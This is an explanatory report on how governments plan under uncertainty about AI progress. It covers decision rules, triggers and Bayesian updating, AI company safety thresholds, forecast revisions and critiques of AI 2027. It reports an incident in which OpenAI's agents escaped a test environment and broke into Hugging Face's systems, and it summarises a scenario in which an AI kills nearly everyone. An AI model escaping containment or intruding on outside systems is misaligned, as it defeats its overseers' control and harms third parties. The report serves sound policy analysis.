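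The agency's managers then asked what they had to do immediately and what they could put off. RAND tested a version of the plan that kept the same early investments. Every five years, the agency would check whether the gap between projected supply and demand had grown too large, and take corrective action if it had. Failures fell to about 30. The agency chose this version and added more water recycling and storage, which reduced failures to 25. A plan with every proposed improvement would have prevented almost all the remaining failures, but the agency judged it too difficult to carry out.

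The reduction from 120 failures to 30 is impressive, but the simulated agency always acts when the gap crosses the threshold, while a real one might delay because of an election or a tight budget. As with GO-Science's scenarios, the share of futures in which something happens is not its probability, so the 120 failures do not imply a 60% chance of failure.

In another case, RAND used the method to identify an assumption that had determined the result of earlier analyses. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a law that backed private insurance against terrorism. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury calculated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, but both assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied this and sixteen other factors and found that renewal would save money at almost any other level of compensation.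 Congress renewed the law.

Robust Decision Making is harder to apply to AI. The water agency could rely on an established type of water supply model, but nobody has an equally reliable model of how AI progress will affect a benefits office. The ministry could still use a simple spreadsheet to vary when the systems become capable, how many claims it receives and how long its supplier takes to deliver. It might find that flexible capacity fails only when the systems become capable early and the supplier is slow.

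The ministry can't control AI progress, but it can negotiate a guaranteed delivery time. Suppose the guarantee lowers flexible capacity's score by half a point in every scenario but adds four points under rapid progress. Flexible capacity then scores 6.5, 6.5 and −4.5. Its expected value rises to 3.97 and its largest regret falls to 14.5, so it now beats full commitment under both rules. In this example, improving the plan helps the ministry more than debating whether the chance of rapid progress is 23% or 25%.

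### What an option to wait is worth

Flexible capacity is valuable partly because it lets the ministry delay some of its decision until it knows more. The −8 points for rapid progress in the original table assumed that the ministry would notice the change too late to respond. Suppose instead that tests next year will show whether progress is rapid, and that the ministry could then expand quickly enough to earn 4 points. The expected value of the flexible plan would be

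0.77 × 7 + 0.23 × 4 = 6.31

This is 2.76 points more than before, so the right to expand is worth up to that much. It would be worth 1.38 points if the tests detected only half of the cases of rapid progress, and nothing if the results came after the deadline for expanding.

The plan called "wait" also delays the decision, but the ministry prepares nothing in the meantime. By the time the ministry learns that progress is rapid, it may have no contract to expand and nobody trained to use the systems, so it loses 40 points.

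Waiting is most useful when the evidence will arrive soon and an early mistake would be expensive to reverse. For example, the ministry could reasonably delay a large contract until it has test results on real claims, because those could be available within months. It makes less sense to wait for experts to agree on when human-level AI will arrive, because their disagreement may last until it does.

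### Is planning for early arrival cheap insurance?

Many people argue that governments should plan for advanced AI to arrive early because preparing too little would do much more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues write that if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and regulation may be chaotic. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, they add, early preparations will still have produced trained staff and better ways to test AI systems, which are useful anyway.

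One argument against preparation is that it can do harm that is hard to see. Money spent on a speculative future can't go to present problems. Poorly designed rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, discourage open-source development and slow the use of AI for defence. Nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. Sarma and colleagues also warn that the insurance argument, taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of spending, because someone can always point to a small chance of catastrophe.

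The ministry's example suggests that the two sides may be thinking of different preparations. Flexible capacity scores 3 points lower than waiting if progress is slow, but 3 higher if it is moderate and 32 higher if it is rapid. This makes it the better plan under almost any plausible set of probabilities. Even if rapid progress had only a 5% chance, slow progress would need a chance of about 74% for waiting to be better. Full commitment scores 12 points lower than flexible capacity if progress is slow and 2 lower if it is moderate, but 18 higher if it is rapid. It is therefore better than flexible capacity only if rapid progress has a chance above about 24%.

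Sarma and colleagues make a similar distinction. They recommend technical expertise, testing of AI systems and international forums whatever the timeline, and they treat strict near-term safety requirements as a bet that advanced AI will arrive early. For security, they would assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because building unnecessary testing facilities is much less harmful than being unprepared for a dangerous system. This reasoning is convincing for testing, which costs money but restricts few people. It doesn't automatically extend to a rule that stops companies from releasing a product.

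They also argue that governments should support research and skills continuously, because starting and stopping as forecasts change is wasteful. A research programme takes years to produce results, and staff who leave when a government cuts funding may not come back. A department that changed its whole plan every time the median forecast moved would repeatedly risk losing staff and unfinished research.

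### Preparing for an AI crisis

Emergency planners can use scenarios differently, by asking what a government would need to be able to do in each one. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) applies this approach to AI and contrasts it with ranking threats by likelihood and impact. Britain ranked pandemic influenza first on its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

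Their scenario library covers loss of control over AI systems, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each class of risk, they chose three features with two possible values each, giving eight combinations. For cyberattacks, the features were whether somebody intended the harm, whether a few organisations or many had the AI capability, and whether a person had to approve the critical action. Where several published scenarios fitted the same combination, the team chose the more severe. The grid resembles GO-Science's, but the team used it to make the library varied, so they did not cut it down to a handful of narratives.

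They then listed 65 government capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as containing an AI system already in use. Raters ask whether each capability would be relevant in a given scenario, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. Raters also score its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3.

A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. Under the paper's "no-regret" rule, a capability counts in a scenario if it is relevant, scores at least 2 for effectiveness, and avoids the worst score for side effects. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries met this test most often. Mengesha and colleagues recommend two inexpensive steps for governments to take before any crisis: choose a lead institution for each type of crisis, and check that they have working relationships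 with AI companies and allied regulators.

The results are tentative because the team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings for each. It found that government could improvise only one of the 13, and that a loss-of-control crisis could require as many as 12 of them at once. It also reports that most decision rules produced a similar ranking, which would let a government act before settling its attitude to risk. But four of the five rules in the pilot required the same minimum score for effectiveness, so some of that agreement follows from how the team defined the rules. Under a stricter rule that counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis, containing AI systems in use came top, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in only 4%.

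The term "no-regret" is also too strong. Every scenario in the library is a crisis, so a measure can pass the test without being useful in a future where no crisis happens. A government might then regret the expense, though only slightly for a step as cheap as naming a lead institution. The library also leans towards severe scenarios and, by the team's own assessment, fits Take-Off better than Slow Burn, so weighting every scenario equally favours measures suited to rapid progress.

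### The limits of flexibility

Flexible capacity earns 3 points less than waiting in slow progress and 18 less than commitment in rapid progress. Its right to expand may also be worth less than it seems. If every department has a similar contract with the same two suppliers, rapid progress will lead them all to ask for more computing power at once, and the suppliers may not have enough. A stress test of one department would not show that the contracts could fail together.

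Some decisions also can't be undone. The ministry can cancel a computing contract and pay a penalty, but it can't quickly replace hundreds of case workers with twenty years' experience. A company that publishes an AI model for anyone to download can't recall the copies. It makes sense to demand stronger evidence for such decisions than for easily reversed ones. Delay can also have irreversible effects. Sarma and colleagues point out that unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years of legislation and administration to expand, so a government that waits for mass unemployment will be too late to protect the first people who lose their jobs.

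Finally, officials can call a plan robust because it does very little. For example, the ministry could publish principles on using AI in benefit decisions. Workshop participants might mark this plan as robust in all five GO-Science scenarios because it is possible in any future. But if the ministry did nothing else, it would lose about 40 points in rapid progress, the same as if it had waited. Comparing each plan with the best alternative in the same scenario makes this failure obvious, because the regret would be about 50. In the original table, the boldest of the three plans has the smallest worst-case regret.

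## Warning signs, triggers and revised forecasts

The ministry's right to expand its computing contract has value only if officials notice in time that they need to use it. They have to choose what to watch, decide in advance at which reading they will act, and check that they can complete the expansion before they need the extra computing. Flood planners face the same problem, because defences take decades to build and nobody knows how fast the sea will rise.

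### A plan with places to change route

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a method for making plans that change as the future unfolds. The planner defines success in measurable terms, lists possible actions, and estimates when each would stop achieving it. That moment, the action's sell-by date, comes sooner in some scenarios than in others. A pathway is a sequence of actions in which a new one takes over when the previous one expires. The planner draws the pathways like a metro map, with stations marking where the plan can switch from one action to another.

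The test case was the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies large parts of the Netherlands in dry periods. A plan would succeed if, for the next century, it prevented floods, kept water shortages to about once in ten years at most, and did not harm nature. Some of the options for water supply are listed below, with lake levels measured from a fixed reference height.

| Action | Sell-by date | Relative cost |
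| --- | --- | --- |
| Let the lake level vary more flexibly | 2030–2040 | Little or none |
| Raise the lake to +0.1 m with existing structures | 2050–2060 | Little or none |
| Manage regional water use better | 2050–2070 | Low |
| Raise the lake to +0.6 m in spring | 2070–2090 | Low |
| Switch to crops that tolerate salt or drought | After 2100 | Medium |
| Raise the lake to +1.1 m in spring | After 2100 | Medium |

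Raising the lake to +1.1 m would work until after 2100, but it costs more than most of the alternatives, threatens shallow-water habitats, and is unnecessary before about 2080. The plan therefore starts with flexible levels and more efficient water use. Meanwhile, planning rules keep new buildings from preventing a higher lake later.

Haasnoot and colleagues also mapped the policy routes that people with different values would prefer. Those who trust government control, put the environment first or trust markets would choose different measures later in the century, but all could accept starting with more efficient water use. Experts who disagree about AI in 2035 may likewise agree on what a ministry should do next year.

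In this method, a signpost is a quantity the planner tracks, and a trigger is the value at which the planner acts. A good signpost shows a change early enough to be useful. Peak river flows vary so much from year to year that a real trend is very hard to detect, so Haasnoot and colleagues suggested instead watching the area of farmland and the crops grown on it, which change slowly and are easy to monitor.

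The sell-by dates came from expert judgement and the results of earlier models, and they proved fragile. The existing policy was first expected to last about 30 years, but newer model results suggested about 50. A trigger tied to a measured quantity is safer than one tied to a calendar date, because it stays valid when the model changes.

### Leaving enough time to respond

Most actions take years to carry out, so a planner who waits until the current plan stops working will act too late. London's tidal flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, shows how easily planners underestimate the time needed. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* explains that the agency checks indicators such as sea level and the condition of defences every five years, and updates the plan every ten.

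The first full update, in 2023, brought several deadlines forward. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, an upgraded or new Thames Barrier has to be working by 2070. The agency moved the deadline for choosing a design from 2050 to 2040 to leave enough time for planning and approval. It also now allows 10 to 15 years, rather than 5, for planning defence upgrades downstream of the barrier.

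For a quantity that doubles at a steady rate, the planner can calculate how early the trigger has to be:

trigger level = level at which the response must be ready ÷ 2^(response time / doubling time)

Suppose the ministry's small contract becomes inadequate once AI can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours. Expanding the contract takes 14 months, including the time to notice the change and approve the spending. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, the ministry has to act two doublings early, so the trigger is 40 hours. If it doubles every four months, the trigger is about 14 hours.

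A ministry with a 40-hour trigger would be waiting for a reading well above the 16 hours that METR can currently measure reliably.

A low trigger also produces more false alarms, so it makes sense for the response to be cheap. At 14 hours, the ministry could ask its supplier to reserve capacity, and at 40 hours it could decide whether to pay for it.

Checking every five years, as on the Thames, would be far too slow for AI. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, it will grow nearly 400-fold between checks. Sarma and colleagues think even annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s, and they recommend following several indicators in real time.

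### How far one observation should change the odds

A trigger is most useful when the possible readings would lead to different plans. Bayes' rule shows how much a reading should change the probability of each scenario:

P(scenario | observation) = P(scenario) × P(observation | scenario) / P(observation)

In its earlier comparison of plans, the ministry gave slow progress a weight of 28%, moderate progress 49% and rapid progress 23%. Suppose it now runs a trial in which an AI system has to decide 95% of routine claims correctly without help. Officials think the system has a 10% chance of passing if progress is slow, 40% if moderate and 80% if rapid. The system passes.

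| Scenario | Weight before | Chance of passing | Product | Weight after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 28% | 10% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Moderate | 49% | 40% | 19.6% | 48% |
| Rapid | 23% | 80% | 18.4% | 45% |
| Total | 100% | | 40.8% | 100% |

The products add up to 40.8%, the overall chance of a pass. Dividing each product by that total gives the new weights. The probability of rapid progress is now well above the roughly 24% at which full commitment overtook flexible capacity. With the earlier payoffs, commitment scores about 6.6 points and flexible capacity only 0.2.

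A failure would also have shifted the weights, to 43%, 50% and 8%, because the chances of failing are 90%, 60% and 20%. Flexible capacity would then have scored 5.8 points against 1.1. The trial is worth running because its result determines which plan the ministry chooses. If the ministry would choose the same plan after either result, it could skip the trial and save the money.

All of this depends on the chances of passing that officials assumed.

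| Assumed chance of passing (slow, moderate, rapid) | Slow after a pass | Moderate after a pass | Rapid after a pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10%, 40%, 80% | 7% | 48% | 45% |
| 10%, 70%, 80% | 5% | 62% | 33% |
| 30%, 40%, 50% | 21% | 50% | 29% |
| 40%, 40%, 40% | 28% | 49% | 23% |

In the last row, the trial is equally easy in every scenario, so passing it does not change their probabilities. Only the ratios between the chances of passing matter, so chances of 5%, 20% and 40% would give the same result as the first row. Officials should write down their assumptions before the trial, because afterwards it is tempting to choose ones that favour a plan they already like.

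Officials also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the system passes a second trial and they apply the first row again, as if the two results were independent. The probability of rapid progress rises to 64%. But if the same ability produced both passes, the second adds very little evidence, and the probability should stay close to 45%. This is an easy mistake because scores on AI benchmarks tend to rise together.

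### Indicators for AI, and the doubt about tripwires

Sarma and colleagues propose five areas for decision-makers to follow, each linked to a question on which forecasters disagree.

| Area | What to watch | Question it bears on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning on unfamiliar problems | Tests designed to resist memorisation | Can current methods lead to general reasoning? |
| Automation of AI research | Share of research tasks that AI does, and its part in new ideas | Will AI speed up its own development? |
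| Economic usefulness | Productivity, and adoption beyond pilot projects | How far does economic change lag behind ability? |
| Investment in computing power | Cost of training, and what extra spending buys | Will larger systems bring diminishing returns? |
| Sensitive abilities | Tests in cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous operation | Can AI carry out dangerous operations, or only describe them? |

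The list is sensible, but the readings go out of date quickly. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that AI was well below expert level on the FrontierMath problems, but by September its score had reached 94%.

They also suggest that planners rethink scenarios with long timelines if either of two triggers is met: AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The software trigger may already have been met, since GO-Science cited early signs in June 2026 that AI could do weeks-long tasks. But the trigger doesn't specify how many projects AI must complete, how often it must succeed or who will judge, so two officials could disagree about whether the same evidence meets it.

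Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers but doubt that any indicator should work as an automatic "trip wire". AI has passed professional exams, reached top scores on tests meant to last for years and gained users very quickly, but no single milestone has changed policy dramatically. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance when AI crosses them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

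Those arguments are reasonable, but the history is weaker evidence than it looks, because governments had not agreed beforehand to do anything when AI passed a law exam. Their inaction shows that milestones don't prompt a response by themselves, which is a reason to agree on responses in advance. A fairer test would use thresholds with a response already agreed.

### What happened at the companies' thresholds

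Some AI companies have written such thresholds into their rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates how dangerous its models are in fields such as cybersecurity, with Critical as the highest level. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company had already paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls.

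This looks like a tripwire that worked, since OpenAI acted before it had confirmed the rating. But the company linked its new safeguards to both the threshold and an incident in July, when its AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outsiders can't tell whether the threshold alone would have led OpenAI to add the safeguards.

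The pause also covered only part of the work. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating. The threshold affected the conditions of the release but did not prevent it. Within days, the company began releasing the model with limits on its cyber abilities.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI also began rewriting the framework itself after Astra neared the threshold, and that the company's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%. A company that rewrites a rule just as the rule starts to constrain it may be learning from experience or giving itself more room. Comparing what the old and new versions require at the same level of ability would show which.

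In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its policy pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

In November, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He said that the company had raised the standard it wanted to meet before training began, and that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

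Companies did slow down in 2026, but no threshold determined when or for how long. This fits Sarma and colleagues' view that indicators are better at prompting a reassessment than at dictating a response. The evidence is thin because it comes from two companies that describe their own conduct and can change their own rules. A ministry could still use triggers to prompt a reassessment by specifying who must meet when one is reached, how soon, and which options they must consider.

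#### Thresholds that competitors share

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold, so that caution would not put a company at a commercial disadvantage. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that the first requirement would be for developers to show that they could monitor what their systems were doing.

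Competitors would also need a common measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity a week earlier, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower scores are better. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the logarithm of the score was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they would be.

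If those are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next piece of text a typical probability of 37%, GPT-4 gave it 40%, and a model at 0.69 would give it 50%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ by only three percentage points despite their very different abilities, so a trigger on this scale would require precise measurement.

A limit on perplexity would also be easy to get round. Laboratories test on different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing the score the company recorded earlier. A company could respect the limit while its models became more dangerous. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures. Neither his proposal nor OpenAI's is in force.

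### Why forecasters change their dates

Planners also watch the forecasts themselves. When a well-known forecast date changes suddenly, they need to know why before treating the change as a warning sign.

Sometimes a forecast changes only because time has passed. The ministry's second adviser gave a 55% chance that AI would be able to decide routine claims by the end of 2030, with a median of 2030. If it still can't at the end of 2028, she removes the 30% she had given to 2027 and 2028 and scales the remaining 70% up to 100%. The chance of arrival by the end of 2030 falls to 36%, and the median moves to the end of 2031. This revision doesn't mean she has changed her mind, since she had originally given a 70% chance that AI would not be able to decide routine claims by the end of 2028.

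New data and new models can each move a date too, and a revision is hard to interpret when a forecaster changes both at once. The nine-run simulation described earlier, which started from a time horizon of 12 hours, had a median in autumn 2028. If a new test showed the starting horizon was 24 hours, the median would move about four months earlier. If the forecaster kept the old data but assumed that each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the median would move about ten months earlier. Making both changes would move it about a year earlier, and most of that shift would come from the new assumption rather than the new data.

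The AI Futures Project's revisions mix the two in this way. Sarma and colleagues note that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. His median was already 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, so the revision was closer to two years than three.

The team replaced its forecasting model in December 2025, so the delay wasn't necessarily just a response to disappointing AI progress. In 2026 the team moved its dates earlier again, but it also made further changes to its model. A forecaster can make such revisions clearer by also publishing the date the old model gives with the new data.

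Sarma and colleagues put Metaculus's 2025 forecasts for general AI at roughly five years away, or about 2030. The median was 2033 in February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, and October 2032 in late July, according to Metaculus's own list of questions. If these figures refer to the same question, the forecast date became about three years later, then at most a year earlier.

The same list shows how much a definition can matter. On the same day in July, the median was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". A headline writer who switched from one question to the other would report a four-year revision even though no forecaster had changed their mind.

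Large revisions can also happen when the definition stays the same. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. Measured from the year of each survey, both waits shrank by a little over a third, the first from 38 years to 24 and the second from 142 years to 93. The surveys were only a year apart, so new evidence is a plausible cause, though a change in who answered may also have contributed.

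Sarma and colleagues regard revisions in either direction as healthy. They think the difference between 2027 and 2030 matters much less to decision-makers than the move away from mid-century dates over the past five years. That may be true of general preparations, but the difference matters to the ministry because its contract depends on whether the systems will be ready by 2030.

### How quickly a scenario set goes out of date

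Scenarios also go out of date. GO-Science wrote its first set in 2023 for a summit and published it in April 2025, about a year and a half after the summit. It replaced the set 14 months later, in June 2026.

According to GO-Science, the length of software task that AI could complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. DeepSeek's model had challenged America's lead in AI three months before the first set came out. The first set's low outcome for 2030 was AI that acted only when prompted. By 2026, GO-Science described systems that planned and carried out long tasks with minimal human intervention, so AI had passed the low end of the range four years early.

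An annex to the 2026 report compares the two sets.

| First set | Closest scenario in 2026 | Main changes to scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Access from 1 to 2, adoption from 2 to 1 |
| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability from 3 to 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption from 3 to 5 |
| AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | Safety from 4 to 1, cooperation from 2 to 1 |
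| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | |
| None | Augmented Growth | New scenario |

Most of the basic stories held up, but the descriptions of AI in them went out of date much faster. GO-Science dropped the name "AI Disappoints" and the idea behind it because it now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if progress slows.

Some of the score changes reflect new definitions rather than changed expectations. Open Frontier's capability score fell from 3 to 1 when GO-Science rewrote the scenario to represent a slowdown. On the new scale, a score of 1 still means systems substantially better than those of 2026. A department that had entered the old scores in a spreadsheet could not simply replace them with the new ones.

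The delay probably did more harm to outside readers, who had only the published text, than to departments that could go back to GO-Science for advice. A warning about when to stop relying on the text could have helped both groups. GO-Science could attach a trigger to the 2026 set by promising a review as soon as AI clearly passes the lowest capability score, whatever the year. GO-Science would have to start work before then, because the last update involved rewriting the evidence, expert workshops and peer review.

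## How published AI scenarios were received

Many people who have an opinion about a scenario know it only from a headline, an interview or a video, each of which leaves something out. *AI 2027* spread more widely than any other scenario.

### How many people read *AI 2027*

The authors published the first audience figures themselves. A few weeks after the scenario came out, AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* reported that almost a million people had visited the website and 166,000 had watched an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The visitor count includes people who left after looking at the first chart.

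The reported readership grew as other people repeated it. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote that over a million people read the story in its first few weeks. The website had almost a million visits in that time, which can't support her claim. In 2026, Rodriguez and Cox wrote that millions had read it, which may be right, since the website has stayed up. 80,000 Hours is not a neutral source, because it also runs a video programme about the risks of AI.

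The 80,000 Hours video about the story, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, probably reached more people than the text did. The charity reports that the video had passed 10 million views by March 2026. A few months earlier, it had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of viewing, an average of just over nine minutes per view, or 29% of the video. In a later interview with Kokotajlo, 80,000 Hours called the video a "rough summary" of his forecast. The charity has no good data on whether the video changed what anyone did.

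Rodriguez also says that Vice President JD Vance read the story. An encyclopedia article, *AI Futures Project*, says that he "reportedly" read it and referred to its warnings in conversations about international coordination on AI. It is plausible that he read it, since he has discussed AI with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, as Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* mentions, and Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo in May 2025. The claim that he referred to its warnings matters much more, because it would mean that the story had entered diplomacy, but "reportedly" is weak support for it. Reading the story also wouldn't show that Vance agreed with it or changed a policy because of it.

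#### The story without China

*AI 2027* reached Chinese readers within a day, but often without the parts about China. Sina Finance and The Paper, two large news sites, carried an article with a timeline of the scenario. It kept the dates and technical milestones, including general AI in July 2027, but removed every event involving China. A 46-minute clip of the Patel interview on the video site Bilibili ended before the section on the race with China. It isn't clear whether the writers censored themselves or followed instructions. The original website remained accessible in China, but a full Chinese translation had only 105 views that April.

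Readers on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, openly discussed the missing parts in a thread with about 155,000 views. Many objected that the story treated China as the villain, and some dismissed it as partly science fiction. Others took it more seriously because of Kokotajlo's earlier predictions.

### From a spread of dates to a headline

The AI Futures Project's forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI, but their median estimates were later. Within weeks of their publishing the scenario AI 2027, a reader wrote an alternative story in which a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delayed AI into the next decade. The forecasters explained part of the gap between 2027 and their medians by replying that if each such shock had a 30% chance, none would belong in the most likely story, yet at least one would probably happen.

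Some press coverage presented *AI 2027* simply as a forecast. The New York Times introduced Douthat's *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025) with the line "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". The Star's column *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), published in the first week after the scenario's release, called it a forecast in the headline but a detailed fictional scenario in the text. Coverage also tends to omit the second ending, in which people survive. Semafor later summed up the story as a prediction that humanity "doesn't make it" if AI progress continues unchecked, which is a fair account of the race ending but not of the whole scenario.

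Kokotajlo and colleagues were partly responsible for how "AI 2027" was read. They put a year in the title, called the scenario their "best guess" and gave "predictive accuracy" as their goal. They added the note explaining that 2027 was their mode on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, when the headlines and the video had already been circulating for months.

The encyclopedia article says that the press covered the authors' move to later dates. It attributes to Kokotajlo the explanation that progress towards fully autonomous AI research looked slower than he had first forecast. That explanation is incomplete, because the team had also changed its forecasting model. Public response to the team's move back towards earlier dates in 2026 is harder to trace, and a reader who saw only the first revision would think that the team still expected the later dates.

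Press coverage of the group's next scenario was clearer. In July 2026, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* described a plan in which America and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Without the plan, superintelligence arrives in 2030. The group called the story "a recommendation, not a prediction", and journalists mostly kept that distinction. Axios' *First look* (2026) called it a "prescription", and Semafor wrote that the group was advocating a pause. Stating the purpose in the first lines seems to have worked better than adding a note seven months later, although a recommendation is also easier to recognise than the difference between a mode and a median.

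### The main criticisms, and the replies

#### Precise numbers for things nobody has measured

*AI 2027* gives figures for computing power, the speed of research and public opinion, with charts that change as the reader scrolls. Critics say the figures and charts make guesses look like measurements. Ali Farhadi, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, said within a week of its publication that the forecast did not seem to have a scientific basis.

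The authors answer that claims about the future are usually too vague to check, and that concrete ones let people see later who was right. For example, they predicted that 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll. When challenged, they pointed out that 1% had recently named climate change, and doubted that AI would attract more than four times as much concern. Readers can check the 4% figure, but they could not tell from the story that it came from a rough comparison.

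The authors also invited critics to bet against them, and these bets are better evidence of how sure they were than the charts are. One bet, at even odds, is on whether AI will match the best human programmers by the end of 2028. In another, with the researcher Jan Kulveit, the authors win $800 if *AI 2027* proves as accurate as Kokotajlo's 2021 story and lose $100 if it doesn't. That bet is worth taking if the chance of winning is above one in nine (100 ÷ 900), so accepting it required little confidence.

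#### One bottleneck could slow everything

The most important technical dispute, apart from the one over the accelerating curve in the authors' timeline model, concerns what happens after AI starts to automate research. The supporting forecast estimates that reaching superintelligence would take about a hundred years without AI's help, and about one year with it. The software developer Steve Newman objected that this amounts to betting against Amdahl's law, which states how much a whole process speeds up when only part of it does. If a share b of the work can't go any faster and the rest goes s times faster, then

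overall speed-up = 1 / (b + (1 − b) / s)

The AI Futures Project's summary of Newman's argument puts the speed-up at 250 times. If everything goes 250 times faster, a hundred years of work takes about five months.

| Share of the work that can't go faster | Overall speed-up | Time for a hundred years of work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 250 times | 5 months |
| 1% | 72 times | 17 months |
| 10% | 10 times | 10 years |

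The authors endorsed a reply by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He argued that by that stage of the story, AI is better than the best human researchers at everything, so no task still requires people. He accepted that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still be a serious bottleneck, but thought that much better researchers might get over a hundred times more out of the same computers. His reasoning was that the best human researchers probably use computing power about ten times more effectively than the median employee of an AI company, and he saw no sign of the gains levelling off within the human range.

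Greenblatt's reply deals with tasks that are hard to automate, but it doesn't settle the matter, because experiments that need a fixed amount of computing time could make up the last 1% or 10% of the work. The choice between five months and ten years depends on the size of that remainder, which nobody has measured.

The analyst Azeem Azhar raised a smaller objection, that American tariffs could add 15% to 17% to the cost of an AI data centre. The authors replied that the computing power used for the largest AI systems was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 17% setback means a delay of only about six weeks.

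#### Who gains from the story

Predictions of fast AI progress suit AI companies because they raise money on the promise of enormous changes soon. A scenario in which the leading company transforms the world within three years could work as an advertisement, even if the scenario ends badly.

Any benefit to AI companies from AI 2027 is weak evidence of its authors' motives. Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he thought it was acting recklessly, and in one ending the leading company's product kills nearly everyone. Some Zhihu users suspected instead that the authors wanted to influence American policy. A forecast can also help a company and still be accurate. The criticism is more useful when applied to how companies in the scenario raise money. The policy writer Anton Leicht argued that they would have to deploy AI widely and successfully to keep attracting investment, and that this would slow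 them down. The authors thought private demonstrations to investors would be enough for the year the companies needed, and cited a company valued at $30 billion that had never made a product.

#### Whether a race with China is inevitable

In both endings, China is close behind, and fear of losing to it drives the American company's choices. Critics worry that readers will conclude winning is the only option. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher who mostly liked the story, doubted that one American company would be clearly ahead or that China would be clearly behind. The authors replied that most industries have a leader, and that even a small lead in time would become a large gap in ability once AI speeds up research. They have since cut their estimate of the leading company's margin over its rivals to between zero and two months, which moves them closer to Harms on whether one company would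 be clearly ahead.

Their stronger defence is that nearly everyone dies in the race ending, so it is a strange argument for racing. They also said that the story was not a recommendation. But neither ending includes the option of a government agreeing on limits with China before the crisis. *AI 2040*, published fifteen months later, is built around such an agreement, with checks that each side is complying. It is the best answer to the criticism, but it also suggests that the criticism had some merit.

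#### Defences that stand still

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticised the race ending on different grounds. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) pointed out that the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everybody else's defences barely change. In the story, medicine can cure cancer and ageing by early 2029, yet in mid-2030 an AI releases a dozen engineered diseases that spread undetected through the world's cities.

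Buterin estimates that better air filtering could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of four, rapid detection of infections by three, and modest improvements to immunity by 1.5, which multiply to a factor of 18. A person with measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, infects perhaps 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. An eighteenfold cut would bring that to one or fewer, and the outbreak would stop growing. The calculation assumes that the measures work independently and that nearly everyone adopts them.

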